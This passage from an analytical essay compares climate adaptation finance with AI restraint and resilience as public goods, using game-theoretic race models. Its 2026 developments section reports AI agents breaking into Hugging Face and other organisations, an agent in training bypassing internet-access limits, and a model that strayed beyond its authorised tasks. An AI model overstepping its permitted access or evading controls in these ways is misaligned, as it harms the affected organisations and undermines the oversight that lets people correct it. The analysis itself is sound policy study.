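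Calling adaptation a global responsibility is a claim about who should pay for it, though, while calling it a global public good is a claim about who benefits and whether anyone can exclude them. The whole world could have a duty to pay for a sea wall in Bangladesh even if the wall made nobody outside Bangladesh safer. The cross-border effects are therefore stronger evidence than a duty to pay that adaptation is a global public good.

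Most kinds of adaptation can affect other countries and still mainly benefit the country that pays for them. Suppose a flood defence would prevent 100 of damage, of which 10 would have fallen on other countries. The country that builds it gains 90, so it would turn down a worthwhile defence only if the cost were between 90 and 100. If an emissions cut also brought a benefit of 100, but shared equally among ten countries, each would gain 10, and a country acting alone would turn down every worthwhile cut that cost between 10 and 100. A modest spillover therefore leads to much less undersupply of adaptation than free riding does of emissions cuts.

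The 10% in this example is only illustrative. The true share varies widely, and may be close to zero for a town's drains and well over half for a small country's crop research. It makes more sense to treat weather observation and crop research as international public goods than to treat all adaptation that way. The spillovers from a dam or a flooded factory also tend to affect particular neighbours and trading partners, which can deal with them without a global treaty.

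### Reason to adapt but no money

The second premise can fail even if all the benefits of adaptation go to the country's own people. A country has reason to adapt if those benefits exceed the costs, but it can do so only if it can raise the money and has people who can plan and carry out the work.

The UN Environment Programme found in its 2025 report on adaptation that $1 spent on coastal protection can prevent $14 of damage, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Developing nations at risk as climate adaptation finance lags* (2025). But a poor country that borrows for such a project can't use the savings to repay the loan, because they are avoided damage, such as houses that didn't flood. A solar farm earns money by selling electricity, while the government has to repay a loan for a sea wall from taxes. Gabbatiss (2025), in *Why COP30's 'tripling adaptation finance' target is less ambitious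 than it seems*, also says that adaptation attracts less private investment than clean energy because its returns are low.

Disasters can make borrowing harder. A flood can destroy businesses that paid taxes and force the government to borrow for repairs, which leaves less money to prepare for the next flood. UNEP calls this an "adaptation investment trap".

The 2026 edition of UNEP's *Adaptation Gap Report*, published on 4 November, compares what developing countries need with what they get. Down To Earth's *$305 billion needed, $28 billion delivered* gives the main figures:

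| | Billion dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Estimated need of developing countries by 2035 | 305 |
| The same need with inflation included | 420 |
| Public finance from developed countries in 2024 | 28.2 |
| Developing countries' own public spending | about 50 |
| Finance from other developing countries in 2024 | 9.7 |

Developing countries already spend nearly twice as much of their own public money on adaptation as they receive from developed countries. This partly supports the textbook argument, because governments are paying for adaptation without waiting for others. But their own spending covers only about a sixth of the need UNEP estimates for 2035, before inflation.

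The burden is heaviest in the poorest countries. UNEP estimates that low-income countries may need to spend around 4% of their GDP on adaptation. If a government collects 15% of GDP in taxes, that is more than a quarter of its tax revenue. In the main decision of the 2025 climate summit, published in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2026), governments noted that 60 developing countries had submitted national adaptation plans, but that developing countries faced "significant challenges" in getting the money to carry them out.

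The size of the gap is uncertain. UNEP bases its estimate of needs partly on countries' own plans, and a government that hopes for foreign money has reason to report high needs. In the 2025 report, developing countries put their needs at $365 billion a year, while UNEP's modelling put them at $310 billion. Gabbatiss cites an analysis that attributes most of the difference to middle-income countries. But the $305 billion leaves out most of what private firms and households will need, which could add $260 billion a year in the 2030s.

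Adaptation finance figures may also overstate how much adaptation the money buys. UNEP examined 111 investments by 13 funds and facilities and found a strong adaptation rationale for only 15 of them. Another 75 treated resilience as a secondary benefit, and 21 didn't directly concern adaptation. Loans made up 55% of adaptation finance to developing countries in 2024, and about half of the lending was on commercial terms, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Climate adaptation funding falling far short of what countries need* (2026). A loan helps a country that is short of cash this year, but the country still pays for the adaptation when it repays the loan.

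### What COP30 and COP31 decided

Governments negotiate adaptation finance at the yearly UN climate summits, known as COPs. At COP26 in Glasgow in 2021, they agreed that developed countries should double their adaptation finance from its 2019 level by 2025. That level was $18.8 billion, so most people took the target to be about $40 billion.

At COP30 in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, the least developed countries asked for at least $120 billion a year in grants by 2030. Developed countries opposed new targets that would oblige them to pay more. The final decision, as Third World Network quotes it, calls "for efforts to at least triple adaptation finance by 2035". It dropped the demand for grants and moved the deadline back five years. Gabbatiss notes that it also names no baseline year, so the amount to be tripled is unclear.

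The goal of tripling adaptation finance has no stated baseline, so UNEP estimates that meeting it would bring the total to between $85 billion and $120 billion a year by 2035. The lower figure is about three times what developed countries provided in 2024, and the higher one is three times the Glasgow target. The World Resources Institute's *Reaching $120 Billion in International Adaptation Finance Is Possible* uses the higher figure. Even $120 billion would cover only 29% of estimated needs with inflation included, and $85 billion would cover 20%. Tripling could cover a larger share of needs in the least developed countries and small island states, between 49% and 84%.

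It is also unclear whose money counts toward the COP30 target. The Glasgow target covered only public money from developed countries. The COP30 target falls within a broader goal of $300 billion a year for all climate finance, which also counts private investment that public money helps attract and voluntary contributions from richer developing countries. The World Resources Institute estimates that sources the Glasgow target excluded could supply more than a quarter of the $120 billion.

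COP31, held in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026, did not settle any of this. An early draft of the main agreement included at least $120 billion a year for adaptation by 2035, but Hindustan Times' *The price of no climate deal* reports that negotiators dropped the figure before the final draft. That draft failed, mainly because of a dispute over fossil fuels. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) lists the European Union, the United Kingdom and several climate-vulnerable countries among those that rejected it.

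The COP30 call to triple adaptation finance stands but still has no baseline. Countries pledged only about $50 million to the Adaptation Fund, a UN fund for projects in developing countries, according to Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026). The fund's target for 2026 to 2029 is at least $1.2 billion. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* lists smaller decisions that passed, including further work on indicators of adaptation progress and rules for a programme of climate finance talks in 2027 and 2028.

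### Three reasons to pay for another country's adaptation

A country might pay for adaptation abroad because it benefits from the results, because it helped cause the harm, or because it wants to help people in need. Negotiators usually call all these payments adaptation finance, but the reason for paying affects who should receive the money, how much they should get and on what terms.

Khan and Munira claim that adaptation in one country has effects in others. If so, a country has a selfish reason to fund adaptation abroad. It might pay for a foreign weather station that improves its own forecasts, or for flood defences around a foreign factory that supplies its industry. The money would go where it benefited the donor most, which might not be where people are poorest.

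Responsibility for harm is a reason to pay even if the payer gets nothing back. UNCTAD's *Trade and Development Report 2021* supports this argument by stating that developing countries didn't create the climate threats they now face. On this view, the amount a country owes depends on how much it has emitted and how much damage its emissions have done, and it should pay in grants because a loan makes the victim pay for the repair. The least developed countries' demand for grants at COP30 fits this reasoning well. The Paris Agreement obliges developed countries to provide finance, but neither it nor the COP30 decision specifies how much each country owes.

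Aid depends on what the recipient needs and what the donor is willing to give. It should go wherever it does the most good, which may not be adaptation. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that poor countries could best prepare for climate change by developing their economies, because richer people can protect themselves better from floods, heat and disease. A donor who accepts this argument might reasonably pay for schools or clinics before sea walls. Aid is also easy to withdraw. Gabbatiss notes that developed countries resisted new public finance targets while many of them, notably the United States, were cutting their aid budgets.

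A country might help pay for adaptation abroad because the recipient is poor, because its own emissions contributed to the harm, or because it would benefit itself, and each reason can apply without the others. The Bahamas is rich enough to have little claim to aid, but it has emitted little and stands to lose low-lying land to the sea, so it has a claim based on other countries' responsibility for emissions. A car company's home government might help pay for flood defences in Thailand to protect its own industry, whatever Thailand's income or past emissions. A donor might also help a very poor country prepare for droughts that would have happened even without climate change.

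Even if a sea wall protects only the country that builds it, paying for the wall can be a public good among donors. If Germany and Japan both want Bangladesh to be safer from floods, each would prefer that the other paid. A dollar from either buys the same amount of concrete, so their contributions add up as they do for a total-effort good. The COP30 decision urges developed countries to increase their "collective provision" of adaptation finance, which leaves each country free to wait for the rest. Assigning each country a fixed share based on its past emissions would in principle reduce this problem, because no country could lower its debt by pointing to what others had paid. But governments would first have to agree on the shares, and developed countries have resisted much vaguer obligations.

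## Whether AI restraint is a global public good

Foreigners get most of the benefit when a country cuts its emissions. People who call AI restraint a global public good believe the same of a company that delays a dangerous AI model, or of a government that forbids one. Their argument has three premises:

1. The harm that restraint prevents would have crossed borders.
2. The party that holds back bears the cost.
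3. Others can carry on, and they gain by doing so.

If all three are true, everyone has a reason to leave restraint to somebody else, and the world gets too little of it.

### Harm that crosses borders

Suppose swindlers use a program that imitates voices to phone pensioners in their own country, pretending to be grandchildren in trouble. If the government forbids companies to offer the program in the local language, it protects its own citizens. It has reason to do so whatever other governments do, so this kind of restraint is a local public good. (Many swindlers phone from abroad, of course, and then the government may have to restrain a foreign company.)

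If an AI model helped someone make a contagious pathogen, an outbreak could start in any country and spread worldwide. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so if everyone faced the same risk, about 96% of the people protected by an American company's restraint would live abroad.

But restraint prevents an outbreak only if the would-be attacker can't get the same help elsewhere. If another company releases an equally helpful model six months later, the first company has only delayed that help by six months. The delay may be worth a lot if governments use it to prepare, but the company gave up sales to achieve more than a delay. When a power station burns less coal, by contrast, most of the carbon dioxide it would have emitted stays out of the air.

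Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or switch off an AI system that acts against their wishes. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a public cost because it threatens both the developer and its rivals. If such a system could copy itself onto computers in other countries, national borders wouldn't protect anyone.

Of the three cases, loss of control fits the premise best but has the least evidence behind it, since a global loss of control, unlike a pandemic, has never happened. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. These estimates are opinions, and governments can reasonably disagree about how much weight to give them.

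### How restraint adds up

If five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a global disaster, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If any one of them stops, the chance falls to 7.8%, and each further developer that stops lowers it by nearly the same amount. Restraint among similar developers is therefore close to a total-effort good, like emissions cuts.

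If one of the five is reckless and carries a 20% chance of disaster, while the others still carry 2% each, the total chance is 26%.

| | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| All five carry on | 26% |
| One careful developer stops | 25% |
| All four careful developers stop | 20% |
| The reckless developer becomes as careful as the rest | 9.6% |

One developer's carelessness now accounts for most of the danger, so restraint is close to a weakest-link good. The careful developers can reduce the danger much more by helping or pressing the reckless one to improve than by shutting down.

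Both examples assume that a developer's choices don't affect how the others behave, which is doubtful. If one of the five similar developers stops, its customers and engineers may go to the other four, who then work faster. A rise from 2% to 2.5% in each remaining developer's risk would be enough to bring the total back to 9.6%, where it was before the first developer stopped.

Misuse is closer to a pure weakest-link problem than accidents are. A criminal who wants help with a pathogen needs only one capable model that will give it, so the least restrained of the capable developers sets the level of protection for everyone. Emissions cuts add up, so each country's cuts help even if other countries make none.

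### What holding back costs

A developer that holds back loses sales, and its home country may lose growth, tax revenue and military strength. A state might still accept those losses for its own sake if cutting precautions to develop AI as fast as possible is dangerous enough.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state gains 5% of one year's GDP by racing. It values its own survival at ten years of its GDP, and the survival of the whole world, including the state, is worth forty years of its GDP. The table gives expected losses as percentages of the state's annual GDP, assuming the race has no other effects on anyone else.

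| Risk of global disaster that racing adds | Expected loss to the state | Expected loss to the world | What the state does on its own | What is best for the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 1% | 4% | Races | Racing |
| 0.3 percentage points | 3% | 12% | Races | Stopping |
| 0.8 percentage points | 8% | 32% | Stops | Stopping |

The state will stop racing on its own if racing adds more than 0.5 percentage points of risk, because 0.5% of ten years' GDP is 5% of one year's. The world would want it to stop if racing added more than 0.125 points. Free riding is therefore a problem only between those two figures, where restraint is worthwhile for the world but the state would not stop without a treaty.

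A government that estimates the added risk at 0.3 points and races anyway is free riding, and it might stop if a treaty also bound its rivals. A government that estimates the risk at 0.05 points would have no reason to sign without evidence of danger.

Ten years' GDP is a low value to put on a country's survival. Jones notes that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, which makes sparing one person a 1% risk of death worth $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). At that rate, Americans' survival is worth nearly 120 years of GDP, and a state that used this figure in the example would stop on its own at about 0.04 points of added risk.

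Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to the pandemic, which posed a mortality risk of about 0.3%. The paper's baseline calculation assumes a 1% risk of extinction from AI, half of which could be removed by spending money. Optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade. Less favourable assumptions lower this share a lot, but it stays above 1% in most of the cases Jones considers. These calculations place no value on future generations. Shulman and Thornley, whom Jones cites, likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis can justify large spending against existential risks without counting people who are not yet born.

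A government that thought racing added a full percentage point of risk, and raced anyway, would be harming its own citizens on average, so free riding couldn't explain its choice. To race, a government would have to doubt the risk, expect very large gains or fear what a rival would do if it stopped.

The gains might be far larger than 5% of a year's GDP. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) asks how large a one-time risk of human extinction people should accept in return for AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value slowly, they should accept a 33% risk, but under two more cautious assumptions the figure drops to 2% or less. If AI also halves death rates, the figure rises to about 25% even for cautious people, since they would otherwise die of something else. However, these figures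 compare having AI with never having it, whereas a state that holds back for a few years loses only what the growth and cures would have been worth in the meantime.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, could provoke a war, end in loss of control, or give a few people in the racing country enough power to overturn its democracy. Only loss of control threatens every country equally. The racing country would suffer much of the harm from a war and nearly all the harm from losing its democracy, so it has selfish reasons to hold back.

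Self-interest can also weaken when a country most needs it. According to *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), which models how people weigh the future, the risk of extinction makes a society less patient, since it may not survive to enjoy what it invests in, and so reduces its incentive to prevent extinction. If the state in the example came to value its survival at five years' GDP, it would race until the added risk reached 1 point. Elections may have a similar effect. Roussel and colleagues point out that a governing party competes for power every few years and may therefore make choices that harm the country in the long run.

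### When a rival's gain is a loss

A country that cuts emissions while others don't may end up poorer, but it doesn't risk being conquered as a result. With AI, governments worry that pausing would make them less safe if a rival went on to build a decisive weapon. This rivalry is a separate motive from free riding. A free rider welcomes other states' restraint because it shares in the protection, whereas a rival welcomes it as a chance to get ahead.

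*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the standard model of such a race. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, so caution slows a team down. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 after a disaster, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

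Suppose no team knows how capable any of them is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing safely. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the corner it cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en). (If that comes to more than 1, teams choose full safety.) With μ = 1, the chance of disaster is:

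| | No enmity (e = 0) | Some enmity (e = 0.5) | Full enmity (e = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Five teams | 0% | 60% | 80% |

If there is no enmity between teams, none of them skimps on safety, however many there are. All the danger in this model therefore comes from rivalry and none from free riding, partly because the model assumes that precautions have no drawback for a team except lowering its chance of winning. Only the winner's precautions count toward preventing a disaster. Knowing more about competitors can also increase the danger. With two teams and full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

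Later writers have mostly argued about which of two games describes the race. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced than that both did. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* presents the argument "if we don't build it, they will" as having this structure. In a *stag hunt*, or trust dilemma, each side wants to do whatever the other does. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but a hunter who doesn't expect the other to help is better off chasing a hare.

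Katzke and Futerman think that AI is a stag hunt. The blogger act65 (2025), in *Why AGI is not like climate change*, thinks it is a prisoner's dilemma, and a permanent one. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work about as well as people.) Their payoffs to one state are:

| | act65's prisoner's dilemma | Katzke and Futerman's stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
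| It races and the other holds back | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back and the other races | 1 | 0 |

The numbers in the middle column only rank the outcomes, but they show why the choice of game matters so much. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state races even if it is sure the other will hold back, because it gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. In the stag hunt, racing in that situation would mean giving up 8 for a lower payoff. Since neither state is tempted to exploit the other's restraint, the obstacle to cooperation is fear that the other will race, rather than free riding.

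The stag hunt's payoffs also determine how much trust is enough. If a state thinks the other will hold back with probability p, its expected payoff is 10p if it holds back too and 2p + (1 − p) if it races. It does better by holding back if p is above one in nine, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that checks on an agreement could be far from perfect and still work. But that depends on mutual restraint being worth 10 to each state. If it were worth only 3, each state would need to be at least 50% confident that the other would hold back.

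A state might also race despite knowing the risk. Suppose the United States thinks it would have a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it built one. If it doesn't build one, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. Then it builds, because 10% is less than 20%. An agreement that lowered the chance of China building one to below 10% would reverse the decision, even if the technology were no safer.

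act65 expects climate change to turn from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt as damage mounts, and AI to stay as it is, because a lead in AI doesn't wear out and the race may have only one round.

The claim about climate is doubtful, because in the ten-country example each country does better by free riding, however great the damage is. act65 admits an exception to the claim about AI. If a racer is likely to lose control of what it builds, racing alone is no longer its best outcome, and the prisoner's dilemma starts to turn into a stag hunt.

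Two reports from RAND, a research organisation, reach compatible conclusions. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that countries are more likely to speed up development if the advantage of being first exceeds the risks they perceive. If the risks look greater, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds risks that accumulate over time, which could also create conditions for cooperation.

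Roussel and colleagues put figures on the boundary between the games. Two states each choose to race, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if they win, or to pause, which slows them down but removes the danger. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe costs C. If the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and a state that races alone wins 82% of the time, their formulas give three ranges:

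- If C is below about 1.6, both states race, though both would be better off pausing. This is a prisoner's dilemma.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, they may both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other. This is a stag hunt.
- If C is above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races.

The limits fall to about 0.8 and 2.2 if the outcome is less predictable and a lone racer wins only 68% of the time, because there is less to gain from cutting corners.

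When one state is ahead, the two may choose differently. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, and C is 3. The leader then pauses even though its chance of winning drops to 62%, and the laggard races because its own chance rises from 12% to 38%. The leader's restraint still lowers the risk of catastrophe to about 6%, compared with 15% if both race, because a catastrophe now requires the laggard to win and then lose control.

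The 15% comes from surveys of expert opinion, and the preprint has not been peer reviewed. Two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Their claim that governments increasingly fear a loss of control relies mainly on open letters, polls and the safety institutes that several countries set up in 2023 and 2024. The claim fits poorly with the present American government's stance. Donald Trump's slogan is "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

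In a stag hunt, it matters a lot whether the other side is racing. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, but a company's plan is weak evidence of a state's. If American officials mistake one for the other, their speeches may convince Chinese officials that the United States is racing, and so start the race the Americans fear.

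### What developers did in 2026

Companies have some of the same incentives as states, and in 2026 two of the leading ones temporarily showed restraint. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August.

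At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. A month later, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training bypassed limits on its internet access. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company paused other training of its most capable models, along with tests and uses in which they operate software tools. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*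 (2026).

Both companies paused without waiting for an agreement, so developers do sometimes hold back alone. But each had just seen its own systems misbehave, and another break-in could have brought lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. A company with no interest in anybody else's safety might have done the same. The pauses are therefore good evidence that developers stop when the danger to themselves is high enough, but weak evidence of what they do when most of the danger falls on others.

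Anthropic's change of policy in February is better evidence of rivalry. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Roussel and colleagues' model has the same pattern, in which a state can risk pausing when it is well ahead of its rival but not when the two are level.

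In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators on its own, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). It made no such commitment on pace. Evaluators cost a company little of its position, whereas slowing down alone could cost it a great deal, so this is roughly how one would expect a company to behave if it wanted restraint but feared being overtaken. (A leading company may also like the idea of a slowdown that keeps everyone in their present places.)

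Meta's Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, implying that the industry didn't need to slow down together and mentioning that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Rendall and colleagues note that in August he had written of the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". His public statements fit two explanations. He may think that each company's own caution is enough, in which case Meta doesn't want collective restraint and isn't free riding on it. Or Meta may hope to catch up while the others slow down.

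On this evidence, AI restraint that guards against pandemics and loss of control benefits everyone, as a global public good does, but free riding seems to be a smaller part of the problem than it is for emissions. Developers and governments that race mostly say they fear a rival or doubt the danger. These statements are partly self-serving, since nobody likes to admit to free riding. But they are consistent with the arithmetic, in which a party that believed the risk was even 1% would usually have enough reason to stop out of self-interest.

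### Safety research

Developers can also make AI safer through safety research, without holding back. This research is closer to a best-shot good than restraint is. AI Impacts puts the technical problem of controlling a superintelligence in the same category as asteroid defence, and expects governments would make a substantial attempt to solve it if they weren't racing. Blomquist and colleagues observe that safety techniques tend to spread through the field even if their inventors restrict them at first.

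In the example with five similar developers, the chance of disaster falls from 9.6% to 7.8% if one of them stops. If that developer instead finds a method that halves the risk of any system, and all five use it, the chance falls to 4.9%. The benefit is smaller if the riskiest developer doesn't use the method. In the example with a reckless developer, the chance of disaster falls only from 26% to 23% if the four careful developers adopt it and the reckless one doesn't. Discovering a safety method is a best-shot good, while applying it everywhere is much closer to a weakest-link good.

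Developers also have reason to underinvest in safety research because much of the benefit goes to others, as Blomquist and colleagues note. Jones's estimates apply more directly to this research than to restraint, because Jones takes the development of AI for granted and asks what society should pay to make it safer. But Jones treats society as a single decision-maker, and a country that expects others to pay for the research has reason to spend less than the estimates imply it should.

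Safety research often also makes AI more capable. Teaching a model to follow instructions reliably makes it less likely to do something dangerous and makes it a better product. Companies will therefore pay for much of this research without outside help. They have less reason to pay for work that customers never notice, such as testing whether a model behaves differently when nobody is checking.

The overlap affects states too. Blomquist and colleagues point out that countries may keep safety tools to themselves to protect a technological lead, even though sharing them would make AI safer for everyone. A method kept secret this way is at best a club good. Sharing is also risky, since a rival might use the method to build more powerful systems instead of safer ones. If every developer halved its risk and then took on projects twice as dangerous, the chance of disaster would return to 9.6%.

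## Whether AI resilience is a local good

A hospital that keeps spare copies of its patients' records can recover from a cyberattack even if no other hospital does the same. Countries have as much reason to pay for this kind of resilience as they have to build sea walls, and they can do so without a treaty. But AI resilience also includes catching criminals, repairing software that the whole world uses and spotting new diseases early, and much of the benefit from these measures goes to other countries.

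### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues sort resilience measures by where they interrupt the path from an AI capability to serious harm:

- *Avoidance* makes harmful use of the capability rarer, by making it harder or more costly.
- *Defence* takes the harmful use as given and makes it less likely to succeed.
- *Remedy* takes that first success as given and limits the damage that follows.

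Suppose a criminal gang uses an AI model to search for flaws in a hospital's computer network, so it can lock the hospital's records and demand a ransom. The harmful use is the attempted break-in, and the first harm comes when the gang locks the records. Further damage follows when surgeons cancel operations and nurses can't check patients' drug allergies.

The police can help avoid the attack by arresting gang members, which may also deter other gangs. Such attackers often work from abroad, so Bernardi and colleagues suggest international agreements for tracking and prosecuting them. To defend itself, the hospital can use AI to find and repair the flaws before the gang finds them, and it can keep its scanners on a separate network from its email. As a remedy, it can restore the records from copies the gang couldn't reach, and send ambulances to other hospitals in the meantime. If the gang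 attacked the power grid instead, the hospital would need its own generators, and it would help if the grid's operators had practised restarting the grid.

The effects of the three kinds of measure multiply. If gangs attempt 100 attacks a year on a country's hospitals, 20% of them succeed and each success does $5 million of damage, the expected loss is $100 million a year. Halving any one of these numbers saves $50 million. But if the country has already halved the number of attempts and the share that succeed, halving the damage saves only $12.5 million. So a country with excellent backups has less reason to help catch the gangs.

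That matters to other countries because some of the three kinds of measure tend to have wider benefits than others. Arresting the gang protects every hospital it might have attacked, including those abroad. Repairing a hospital's network protects that hospital, and copies of its records help only its own patients. The pattern is rough, because a vaccine against an engineered disease is a defence or a remedy but can protect the whole world if it stops an outbreak.

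### Eight measures and their reach

The table classifies eight resilience measures by who benefits from them and by how contributions add up.

| Measure | Who benefits | How contributions add up | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital backups | The hospital's own patients | They hardly do, because one hospital's copies can't restore another's records | Local |
| Retraining for displaced workers | The workers, and taxpayers who would otherwise support them | By addition, because each course helps a few more people | Local |
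| Power-grid repair plans | Everyone connected to the grid | Close to weakest-link, because one operator that can't restart its section may hold up the rest | Local, or regional if the grid crosses borders |
| Fixes to widely used open-source software | Everyone who installs the fix, in any country | Best-shot, because one good fix is enough | Global |
| Screening of DNA synthesis orders | Everyone whom an engineered disease could reach | Close to weakest-link, because an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't screen | Global |
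| Disease surveillance | Everyone whom an outbreak could reach | Weaker-link, because a gap in one country delays the warning but others may still give it | Global, if countries share what they find |
| Incident reporting | Whoever can read the reports | By addition, although a tenth report of the same fault adds little | Club if only members see the reports, global if anyone can |
| Access to AI models for defence | Those whom the developer lets in | Best-shot, because the most capable model finds the most flaws | Club |

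Retraining isn't strictly a public good, because a worker who takes a place on a course leaves one fewer for others. It counts as local in the table because the country that pays for it keeps nearly all the benefit. The harm may still come from abroad. If an American company's AI replaces call-centre staff in Manila, the Philippine government has reason to retrain them, although it had no say in the product and may think someone else should pay. Climate adaptation raises the same question of responsibility.

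Anyone may read, use and change the code of open-source software. Companies build much of their own software on it, so one fix can protect hospitals and banks all over the world, but each of them has reason to leave the fix to somebody else. OpenSSL, a program that encrypts traffic for a large share of websites, had very few paid staff when researchers found a serious flaw in it in 2014. Once a fix is written, each user still has to install it, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was. A hospital that takes months to install updates may be in more danger after a fix is published than before, especially if AI can quickly turn the fix into a method of attack.

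DNA synthesis companies make DNA from sequences that customers send them, which is useful for medical research but would also be useful to someone trying to build a virus. A company that screens its orders checks whether the sequence belongs to a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. If 19 companies out of 20 screen but only turn suspicious customers away, an attacker can try them all until one accepts. Reporting the refused orders would help a lot. If each refusal then had a 10% chance of leading the police to the attacker, an attacker who tried the companies in random order would have a 56% chance of being caught before reaching the one that doesn't screen. An attacker who already knew which company that was could order from it first and avoid being reported.

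Screening counts as resilience in Bernardi and colleagues' scheme because it blocks a dangerous use of the AI model without changing the model. But the incentives to screen look much more like the incentives for restraint. The company that screens bears the cost and may lose customers, most of the people it protects live abroad, and one careless supplier can undo much of the protection. So classifying a measure as resilience doesn't show that countries will pay for it.

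### Protection that depends on the neighbours

Even local protection can be worth less if others don't have it. Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, ask whether firms have enough reason to protect themselves against a risk that also depends on what other firms do. In their main example, an airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but has no time to screen those that arrive on a connecting flight from another airline. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 reached the plane this way, in a suitcase that had started its journey in Malta.

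In Kunreuther and Heal's numerical version there are two airlines, and an explosion costs the airline that suffers it 1,000. An airline that doesn't screen has a 20% chance of losing a plane to a bomb it loaded itself and a 10% chance of passing a bomb to the other airline. (The probabilities are absurdly high to keep the arithmetic simple.) Screening costs 185. The expected cost to one airline is:

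| | The other airline screens | The other airline doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|
| It screens | 185 | 285 |
| It doesn't screen | 200 | 280 |

If the other airline screens, screening is worthwhile because it costs 185 and removes an expected loss of 200. If the other airline doesn't, screening reduces the expected loss by only 180, which is less than the 185 it costs. The benefit is smaller because a plane can be destroyed only once, so catching a bomb doesn't help if a transferred bomb destroys the same plane anyway. If each further bomb did as much damage as the first, screening would be worth 200 whether or not the other airline screened.

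So it is stable for both airlines to screen and also for neither to, although both are better off if they do. As in a stag hunt, each needs to be confident that the other will cooperate. A small incentive can be enough to provide that confidence. For example, a fine of slightly more than 5 would make each airline screen whatever it expected the other to do, and neither would pay the fine once both screened.

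The incentive to buy protection can fall further in computer networks than among airlines, because a virus can copy itself to every machine it reaches, whereas a bomb destroys only one plane. With the same probabilities, protection that is worth 200 to a computer's owner when everyone else on the network is protected is worth 180 if one other machine is unprotected, 77 if nine are, and about 1 if 49 are. Hardly anyone in a large, badly protected network therefore has reason to buy protection first. For airlines, the value of screening stays at about 180 however many others fail to screen, because a bag can go to only one airline.

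The same arithmetic shows how a network can recover. Suppose ten hospitals share a network and protection costs each of them 150. If no other hospital has protection, it is worth only 77 to each hospital, so none buys it. If the government requires seven hospitals to have it, it is worth 162 to each of the other three, so they buy it too. Protection is then worth 200 to each of the ten, and none wants to give it up even if the government drops the requirement.

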